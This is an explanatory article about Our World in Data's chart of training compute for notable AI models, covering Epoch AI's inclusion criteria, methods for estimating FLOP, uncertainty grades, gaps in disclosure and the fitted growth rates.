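# Our World in Data's chart of the computation used to train notable AI systems

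## What the chart shows and which models are on it

Our World in Data is an online publication by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit Global Change Data Lab. One of its charts shows how much computation developers have used to train notable artificial intelligence (AI) models since 1950. The data come from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that tracks and forecasts AI development. People widely cite the chart in arguments about how fast AI is advancing and which models governments should regulate.

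Each dot stands for one model. Its horizontal position gives the date on which the developer published, announced or released the model. Its vertical position gives the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, including fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model, usually for a narrower purpose). Some early dates are rough. Contributors who know only the year enter a date in the middle of it, following Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*.

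### Counting operations on a logarithmic axis

The chart measures training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, as Max Roser explained in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022). FLOP is a count of operations, while the similar abbreviation FLOP/s, used by chip makers, is the number of operations per second. An Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card common in AI research, would complete about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP if it ran at full speed for a year, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). At that rate, one card would need about 280 years to match the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

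Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the conventions for putting more than seventy years of machines on one scale. Where an old system worked in whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones. It counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, which matches how chip makers usually quote performance. It does not adjust for precision, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Most models trained before 2019 used 32-bit numbers, and developers have since moved towards shorter formats, so a FLOP for a recent model, at the right of the chart, tends to be less precise than one from the mid-2010s.

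The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) points out that each gridline on the current version marks a thousand times as much compute as the one below it. Steady exponential growth, in which compute multiplies by the same factor every year, therefore appears as a straight line. Where the line bends upwards, the yearly factor has increased.

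The chart uses a logarithmic axis because the models' training compute varies so widely. If Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, sat one metre up a linear axis, GPT-4, from 2023, would sit about four centimetres up and GPT-3 less than a millimetre. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, would be about a billionth of a metre up. The logarithmic axis makes all four visible, but it also makes large differences look small. Doubling a model's compute moves its dot only a tenth of the way from one gridline to the next, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 30 misplaces the dot by about half the distance between gridlines.

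The values below come from an Epoch AI table of notable models, which runs to September 2025. The last column converts them to petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP), the unit used in older versions of the chart.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | In petaFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theseus | Bell Laboratories | 1950 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Perceptron Mark I | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | 1957 | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
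| AlexNet | University of Toronto | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 470 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 310 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 billion |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 500 billion |

The first dot on the chart is Theseus, which is hardly AI in the modern sense. It was a robotic mouse, built by the mathematician Claude Shannon, that found its way through a maze and remembered the route in relay circuits. Our World in Data gives it 40 data points, one for each wall of the maze, and 40 parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). It also lists the training compute as 40 operations, or one per wall, although Theseus did no floating-point arithmetic.

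The Perceptron Mark I, an early neural network built as a physical machine, used some 17,000 times as much. In the thirteen years from AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute rose by a factor of about a billion, or three gridlines on the chart. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4, has no compute value in Epoch AI's table.

### From a 2022 paper to the December 2026 chart

The dataset is older than the chart. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled 123 milestone systems and the compute used to train them, to measure how fast training compute was growing. Their collection had three times as many models as earlier ones, and part of it came from three other tracking projects that agreed to share their records. Several of the paper's researchers belonged to the Epoch AI team, which has kept extending the database since.

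Roser presented the data to general readers in an Our World in Data article in December 2022. The article's chart began with Theseus and ended with systems such as DALL-E, an image generator, and PaLM, a Google language model. Its gridlines were a hundredfold apart, while those on the current chart are a thousandfold apart, so anyone counting lines on an old copy needs to check the spacing first. Six gridlines mean a trillionfold increase on Roser's chart and a million times more than that on the current one.

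Most readers will have seen the interactive version, which had its own page for years. A 2024 copy, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, explains that the publisher divided each of Epoch AI's figures by 10¹⁵ to get petaFLOP, a unit it considered easier to read. This is true for AlexNet, but the figure for Theseus becomes a decimal with thirteen zeros after the point, and the one for Grok 4 is still in the hundreds of billions. By April 2026 the page had become Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), where each dot's colour showed the model's field, such as language or vision. The publisher had separate charts for the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

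Our World in Data rebuilt the chart in 2026. *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) was still a separate page on August 19, but by November 27 its address opened a combined chart, *Notable AI models* (2026). The new chart measures training compute in plain FLOP. One menu switches the vertical axis between training compute, parameters and training data, and another changes the colours. Readers can still colour the dots by domain, but the version Our World in Data now promotes uses blue for models whose developers reported their training compute and brown for the majority, whose compute Epoch AI estimated. Bachler and co-authors used this contrast to call on AI companies to publish the missing numbers.

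Epoch AI records whether a model's figure was reported or came from one of four kinds of estimate, and some models have more than one entry. Our World in Data reduces these categories to two colours. It colours a model as reported if "Reported" is among its entries and as estimated otherwise, including a few models for which Epoch AI has not yet recorded any method. The brown used for estimates therefore covers both careful counts of operations from fully documented designs and guesses from test scores.

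The "retrieved on" date in the section on sources is the best guide to how current a copy is, because it is the date when Our World in Data took the data from Epoch AI. The more prominent "last updated" date is probably left over from an earlier import. The Our World in Data page from April 2026 gives March 12, 2025 as the "last updated" date and March 7, 2026 as the retrieval date. In early December 2026, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* had the same "last updated" date, but the retrieval date was November 26, 2026. Our World in Data had therefore fetched new data at least once without the "last updated" date changing. The suggested citation at the foot of the page contains another retrieval date, but that one refers to the page itself and can be a week or more later.

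### How a model qualifies

Epoch AI decides which models to record and which of those to mark as notable. Our World in Data plots only the notable ones.

A model must meet all the conditions in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* to enter the database. Reliable documentation must confirm that the model exists and matters to machine learning, and the model must include a component that learns and must have been trained. SNARC, a learning machine from the early 1950s, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm it. A historically important theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify because it reports no trained model.

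A recorded model then counts as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, meaning good reason to believe that it was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest;
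- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the other criteria require, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

Our World in Data gives a shorter list that omits staff discretion and the 1% rule. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so under that rule a model that qualifies on cost alone must now have cost at least a few million.

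The state-of-the-art criterion requires the most judgement. The evidence is usually a record score on a recognised benchmark, or standard test. Epoch AI recognises a benchmark that has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, qualified through a comparison with other models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark. Staff also have discretion to include a model that performs unusually well for its cost but holds no record. The paper "Scaling scaling laws with board games" produced no notable model because it had few citations, trained small models and did not attempt a record.

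Epoch AI's pages give different citation thresholds. In July 2026 the FAQ on its database page still had "over 1000 citations", while the inclusion rules had 5,000. None of the three entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, dated June 2024 to July 2025, concerns citations. An older Epoch AI guide, whose edit history ends in February 2024, has the 1,000 figure in the same four-part definition as the FAQ, with no cost criterion. Another answer in the FAQ does include cost and refers readers to the documentation for details. The 1,000 figure is therefore very probably old wording that nobody has replaced, so 5,000 is the figure to cite.

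### A sample of important models

The page for the current chart mentions more than 3,700 models, which is the size of Epoch AI's whole database, not the number of dots on the chart. The chart leaves out models that are not notable, as well as notable models without a compute figure, such as SNARC. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, put the missing share at half of the models.

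The chart does not show typical AI models. A small network that a university group trains for an ordinary paper will usually meet none of the criteria for inclusion. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the chart that "AI models now take 10²⁵ operations to train", because that figure applies only to the models at the top of a selected group. Writers who mean those models can use Epoch AI's narrower term "frontier model", which refers to a model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

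Two of the selection rules directly favour models trained with more compute, which appear higher on the chart. A model that was very expensive to train qualifies on cost alone, even if it broke no record and few people used it, and training cost closely tracks compute. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute, and adds smaller versions only if they are notable in their own right.

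Some models are also judged notable only in retrospect. A model needs years to collect 5,000 citations, so recent models mostly qualify through their cost, users or benchmark results, and others from the same year may qualify later. Historical significance depends on which models later papers, reviews and textbooks treat as influential, and this affects the early decades most. Of the models in the database in June 2026, only 215 dated from before 2010, compared with 3,306 from later years. Epoch AI found the early ones mainly through textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Failed or forgotten lines of work from the 1960s are less likely to appear than work that led to today's neural networks.

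The gaps among recent models have a different cause. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Its coverage is also better for language and vision than for specialised fields such as audio generation.

Entries in the middle of the chart can also change. In 2022 Roser wrote that AlexNet had the largest training computation of any system up to 2012. Epoch AI's 2025 table lists three times as much for SB-LM, a language model from 2007, presumably because Epoch AI added or revised the entry after Roser wrote.

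## How each training compute figure is obtained

Epoch AI obtains training compute figures in five ways. The simplest is to copy the figure the developer published. If there is none, staff count the operations from the model's design and training data, or calculate them from the chips used and the training time. When developers give too little information for either method, staff can estimate compute from the training cost or the model's benchmark scores.

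### Figures that developers report

Even a published figure may need converting before it goes on the chart. Some developers report compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or a little under 10²⁰ FLOP. Others count multiply-adds. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some profilers (programs that measure what the hardware does) count each multiply-add as one operation instead of two, so their figures would be half the size of those in the database.

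Epoch AI's figures cover the final training run and leave out the experiments that led up to it. It is less clear whether they include fine-tuning. Our World in Data defines training compute as pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, plus fine-tuning, but Epoch AI now has a separate column for fine-tuning compute. Our World in Data's definition matches the wording of an older Epoch AI guide, so it probably predates the separate column.

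For most of the chart, it makes little difference whether a figure includes compute used after pre-training. Until recently, developers of most large language models used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, they found ways to use far more compute effectively in the later stages, especially in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A figure for pre-training alone can therefore omit a much larger share of the training compute for a recent model than for an older one. Epoch AI also leaves open whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it.

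### Counting operations

For a language model, the count needs only two numbers, which are multiplied together and then by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. If the developer trains the model on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations a training step takes per parameter for each token. Two are in the forward pass, where the computer runs the data through the model to get an output, multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total. The other four are in the backward pass, where the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer of the model, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's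 inputs, which lets it carry the correction back to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass through that layer.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, the inputs that *Compute FLOPs*, an undated reference page, uses for the same sum:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

This agrees with the 3.1 × 10²³ in Epoch AI's table.

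The shortcut works when a model uses each parameter once per token, but some designs don't. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of parameters all over a picture, so Epoch AI counts the connections in the network instead. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only the parameters in those parts belong in the sum. Word embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, contain parameters but need almost no arithmetic.

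For the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With 7.5 billion tokens, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ if all 213 million parameters are counted, over a third more, and 6.8 × 10¹⁸ if the 62 million embedding parameters are left out. The larger error would move the dot on the chart by only about a twentieth of the distance between two gridlines.

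Epoch AI prefers this method whenever it has the information, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess about how much of the chips' capacity the training used.

### Chips and training time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another, and the work rarely divides evenly among them. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs on many chips and lists published values from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model.

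Our World in Data repeats an illustration from Epoch AI in which a laboratory discloses that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) notes. Forty-five days is about 3.89 million seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the sum is:

30,000 × (3.89 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

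This estimate is a little over twice Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. It would be 3.5 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 5.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so the guess about utilisation changes the result fairly little here.

Other missing details can affect the estimate more. Researchers often don't say which chip they used. Epoch AI may then infer it from the institution and the year, since Google, for instance, tends to use its own chips. If that isn't possible, it can use the average peak speed of the hardware in other papers from the same year. Peak speed also depends on the number format. In Epoch AI's averages for 2021, it was nearly six times as high with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, so guessing the wrong format could throw off the estimate by about the same factor.

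The number format also makes runs on different chips hard to compare, even when no information is missing. Anyone can reverse a fixed rule, such as counting a multiply-add as two operations or accepting integer operations for early machines, but differences in precision are harder to correct for. Chips perform 16-bit operations much faster than 32-bit ones, so a developer who switched to 16-bit could record several times as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time, but each operation would be less precise. The effect on each operation's usefulness depends on the model and the training method, so no single multiplier would make all the runs comparable.

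Number format affects comparisons between old and new models most. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold increase in training compute for a given amount of power to shorter number formats. Its database now has a field for each model's number format, which a language model helps to fill in. On a test set of 192 models, the error rate was 4%.

### Cost and benchmark scores

If only the cost of a training run is public, Epoch AI can estimate how much hardware time the money would buy. For example, $10 million at $2 an hour for each H100 would buy five million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

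Estimating compute from a reported cost is difficult because the cost may include more than the pre-training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for a search for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for later training and related experiments. Converting the whole $10 million into chip time would overstate the pre-training compute fivefold. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, spent $6 million of its $7–8 million total on compute, so the same mistake would cause a much smaller error there.

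Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores only as a last resort. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known. As compute increases, scores on this curve rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. For a model whose compute is unknown, Epoch AI uses the curve to find the amount of compute that would normally produce the model's score. Staff check the results by leaving out some of the scores and repeating the fit, and they take into account what is known about the developer's hardware.

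This works only if the unknown model used compute about as efficiently as the models it is compared with. Epoch AI therefore compared leading language models from 2024 only with models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are harder to assess this way. Epoch AI roughly estimates that their new techniques can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of ten, so a curve based on older models would greatly overestimate their compute.

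Using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores would also be partly circular, because Epoch AI derived the estimates from curves relating the two. Epoch AI advises leaving such models out of that kind of analysis.

### How far off a figure can be

Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

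| Grade | 90% range | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Published figures, or detailed hardware information from a reliable source |
| Likely | 10 times either way | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks on a podcast, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Second-hand reports, or comparison with models of similar ability |

The ranges are expressed as multiples because the chart's axis is logarithmic. The factors of about 3, 10 and 31 correspond to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

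The H100 example would count as confident. Its estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a range of a factor of three in either direction, from about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range includes 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in some AI laws, so even a good estimate can fail to establish whether a model is above or below the threshold.

The standard range is probably too wide in this case. Given the known number of chips and days, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would take a utilisation of about 87%, and Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single chip. A faster 8-bit format could reach the same total at a lower utilisation, so the laboratory would also have to disclose the format to settle whether training reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

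A grade can also make a compute figure look less certain than it is. Epoch AI gives one grade to a model's training compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on the least certain of the three. A model with an exact compute figure and a guessed dataset size therefore gets a low grade. Missing details can also lower the grade by making the compute figure itself uncertain. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on one chip for a week, but its developers did not state the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits. These details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, too much for a confident grade.

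The GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is speculative, because Epoch AI had to work out the hardware and training time from second-hand reports alone. The range runs from about 7 × 10²³, roughly twice the figure for GPT-3, to about 6.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the figure for Grok 4.

Articles about the chart often quote only this widest range, but it applies just to the speculative grade, and many brown dots have much smaller errors. Ritchie wrote that the brown dots can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and Bachler and co-authors wrote 30 "or more". Both fairly describe the worst cases, and "or more" is strictly correct, since one true value in ten should fall outside a 90% range. Epoch AI's own graphs mark speculative models with a question mark.

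Older copies of the data describe the error very differently. A chart of the data that TIME magazine published in 2023 gave the likely error as a factor of 2, or 5 for models whose developers had not disclosed the relevant numbers. Our World in Data's page still mentioned only "some uncertainty" in April 2026. Epoch AI first defined its grades as 90% ranges in June 2024, according to its changelog. The error ranges in the current documentation are the better ones to use, even with an older copy.

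### Models that get no dot

When none of the five methods works, the model is left off the chart. About half of notable models are missing for this reason, and the recent ones missing are mostly frontier models. In December 2026, Ritchie and Our World in Data drew up a timeline of the leading models. None of them had a figure from its developer, and almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough estimate.

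These gaps have grown as companies have withheld the information needed for the estimates. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without parameter counts and dataset sizes, estimators can't count the training operations, and without the duration, they need a leak or a guess to use the hardware method. Benchmark comparisons also become harder, because they depend on other models of similar efficiency whose compute is known.

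Each year, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because in 2025 Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 criteria, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for the lowest score. Still, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025.

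The 13 companies met an average of 26% of the nine compute criteria, and OpenAI and Anthropic met none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but did not give one in 2025. DeepSeek did not publish a total either, but it disclosed its hardware and training time, which is enough for an outsider to make a reasonable estimate.

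Stanford HAI was more optimistic about such estimates, writing that training compute "can be estimated independently" and had continued to rise, even though the leading laboratories had stopped reporting parameter counts. The dates make this easier to reconcile with Ritchie's finding about missing estimates, which concerns models from the year that ended in December 2026. Stanford HAI used a copy of Epoch AI's data from February 12, 2026, and the newest American model labelled on its chart of US and Chinese systems is Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI had estimates for many models up to that point, some with very wide ranges.

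The two accounts are therefore compatible as descriptions of different periods. But Stanford HAI's statement is too strong as a general rule, because independent estimates depend on some of the information that, according to its chapter, companies withhold. The same problem affects the chapter's comparison of countries. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI says it cannot fully support this comparison for recent years because the American developers have not reported their figures.

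## Growth rates drawn from the chart

Errors in individual figures matter less for a growth rate, because the rate is calculated from many models. According to Our World in Data's description of the chart, which Human Progress reprinted, training compute for notable models doubled about every 21 months until around 2010, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off, and has doubled roughly every six months since then.

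Each gridline on the current chart marks 1,000 times as much computation as the one below it, which is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Growth of that size took about 17.5 years at the older rate and takes about five years at the newer one.

### Fitting a line to the dots

To get a rate from the dots, analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log₁₀(C) = a + b × year

C is again the training compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope, the number of tenfold increases per year. The usual method picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the dots. Compute then grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. Doubling a number adds 0.301 to its logarithm, so:

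doubling time = 0.301 / b years

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025 and found that compute grew 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.4 months (log 2 / log 4.7 = 0.45 years). The text above Epoch AI's graph gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months. Epoch AI's headline rounds the doubling time to "roughly every six months".

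Individual models scatter widely around the fitted line. In December 2023 alone, the notable models in Epoch AI's table ranged from 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for VILA-13B, a model from Nvidia and MIT that handles images and text, to 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, more than 20,000 times as much. Over the whole period, publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The fitted rate is therefore a poor guide to how much compute any particular model used.

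### The 2022 estimate

Our World in Data's two rates match the results of Sevilla and colleagues, who fitted separate lines to the models from before and after 2010. They first removed five of their 123 systems, mostly programs from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi, because these used far less compute than others of their time. They also separated a group of unusually large models from the rest.

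| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, without the large-scale group | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9 months |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale group | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17 months |

The ranges come from repeating each fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the models, each time multiplying every compute figure by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors in the estimates. Epoch AI now allows for errors of a factor of 3 to 31, so the published ranges are probably somewhat too narrow.

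The early growth rate is based on only 19 models from nearly six decades. The paper gives two different doubling times for it, roughly 20 months in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion. A fair description is "a little under two years", which is close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The date of the break makes hardly any difference to the growth rates. Many histories start deep learning with AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then. A single trend fitted to all the later models has a doubling time of 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 changes the doubling time before it only from 21.3 to 19.6 months.

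The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is much weaker. The trend begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and Sevilla and colleagues attributed it to companies' willingness to spend far more than before. They chose the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice. Other thresholds gave similar doubling times, between 10 and 12 months, but the researchers said they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and other models. Epoch AI has since replaced it with the simpler top-10 definition of a frontier model.

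Rounding a doubling time also makes a large difference over many years. A later summary of the work of Sevilla and colleagues gives a six-month doubling time and a 55-million-fold increase over 12 years. Doubling every six months for 12 years would give only a 17-million-fold increase. The larger figure matches the unrounded doubling time of 5.6 months.

### OpenAI's faster rate

An earlier analysis, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), found much faster growth. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo.

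OpenAI used only 15 systems, but the small sample does not explain most of the difference. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to roughly the same years, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models. They thought growth may have been faster up to 2017 and then slowed, or OpenAI may have fitted a single trend line to both ordinary models and the new large-scale group, which made the line too steep. They favoured the second explanation.

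The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is also out of date. Epoch AI now lists that model at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1,400 times the figure for AlexNet. Most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into simulated games that produced its training data, so the old and new figures may differ because only one includes those games. The new figure gives a doubling time of 5.8 months between the two models.

However, OpenAI's rate does not depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, came out four years after AlexNet and used 14,000 times as much compute, which is a doubling every 3.5 months.

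### From AlexNet to Gemini

Our World in Data also states in its description that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet, which came out 11 years earlier. Epoch AI's figures support this. But that increase is about 26.6 doublings in 11 years, or one every five months. Doubling every six months would have increased compute only about five-million-fold.

Both rates are correct, but they describe different things. The six-month rate describes the middle of the range of notable models, while AlexNet and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were both near the top of that range when they came out. A rate based on two dots can also change noticeably if one is swapped for a neighbouring dot, whereas a fit to hundreds of models depends little on any single dot. For example, Google announced a smaller model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on the same day as Ultra. Epoch AI puts Pro's training compute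 at 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and comparing AlexNet with Pro would give a doubling every 6.1 months.

### All notable models or only the largest

A line fitted to frontier models is steeper than one fitted to all notable models. With data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for notable models and 5.3-fold for frontier models, and the 90% ranges did not overlap. Many notable models come from universities or specialised fields and use far less compute than frontier models. Including them makes the line for all notable models less steep, and the frontier fit excludes them.

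The table shows Epoch AI's most recent rate for each group, with doubling times calculated from the yearly factors.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year (90% range) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7-fold (4.3 to 5.2) | 5.4 months |
| Frontier models (top 10 at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, recent years only | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months |
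| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold (7.4 to 12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5-fold (4 to 6) | 5.2 months |

The last rate is the most current, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026) uses it as the headline figure for training compute. It is the best rate to quote for today's leading systems, while the 4.7-fold rate is the right one for the chart as a whole.

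The 9.5-fold rate for language models is mostly due to their catching up with the largest AI models. Language models were small in 2017, grew quickly as the field became popular, and caught up around 2020. After that, the top language models grew about fivefold a year.

Growth at the frontier as a whole slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests that developers could scale up quickly until then because their experiments were small for the hardware available, but that going beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters of chips. It is not confident in this explanation. The size of the slowdown also depends on two dots, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. The 4.2-fold rate leaves them out, and including them at the values Epoch AI had at the time lowers it to 3.3-fold.

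Epoch AI also checked whether such rates could have predicted later models. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the rate. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had growth rates of 3.2-fold a year from notable models and 6.9-fold from frontier models, which give between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the upper end is almost nine times the lower end after less than three years of growth.

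### Errors, selection and missing models

At a six-month doubling time, a tenfold error in one model's compute could make the model look about 20 months ahead of or behind the trend, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The same error would barely move a trend line fitted to 428 models, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, so its 90% ranges do not account for such errors. Over a long period, even a large bias has a modest effect on the estimated doubling time. If Epoch AI's figures had gradually drifted upwards by a factor of ten between 2010 and 2025, the true doubling time would be 6.0 months instead of 5.4. A tenfold drift over two years would matter far more. If the figures gradually became ten times too low, a true doubling time of 5.4 months would appear to be 21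 months.

Growth estimates for short periods are uncertain even without bias. For the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth at 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 11.8. That range corresponds to a doubling time of 3.4 to 20 months. The chart can support a statement about growth since 2010, but a claim that growth has sped up or slowed in the past two years needs other evidence.

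Selection affects the slope of the trend line only if it changes over time. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that adding more little-cited models evenly across all periods would lower the line without changing its slope. But Epoch AI's criteria affect periods unevenly. Models that qualify on cost alone are nearly all recent and large, so including them raises the recent end of the line and makes growth look faster.

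Missing frontier models, by contrast, make growth look slower. In Epoch AI's table, seven notable models follow Grok 4, the last of them from September 2025. The one that used the most compute, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 3% as much as Grok 4, and GPT-5 is missing. A line through these last dots would make it look as if training compute had collapsed, but the table lacks most of the models that would show whether it had. Adding them might not continue the old trend either, since Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

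Epoch AI names Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year since then, the largest would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The chart has no dot that could confirm or rule out a run of that size, so the current fivefold rate is partly an extrapolation from 2025.

### Growth in computing capacity

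Epoch AI also publishes growth rates for computing hardware, which are easy to confuse with rates for training compute. It reports that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. This capacity is the combined speed of all the chips, whatever their owners use them for, whereas training compute is the number of operations used to train one model.

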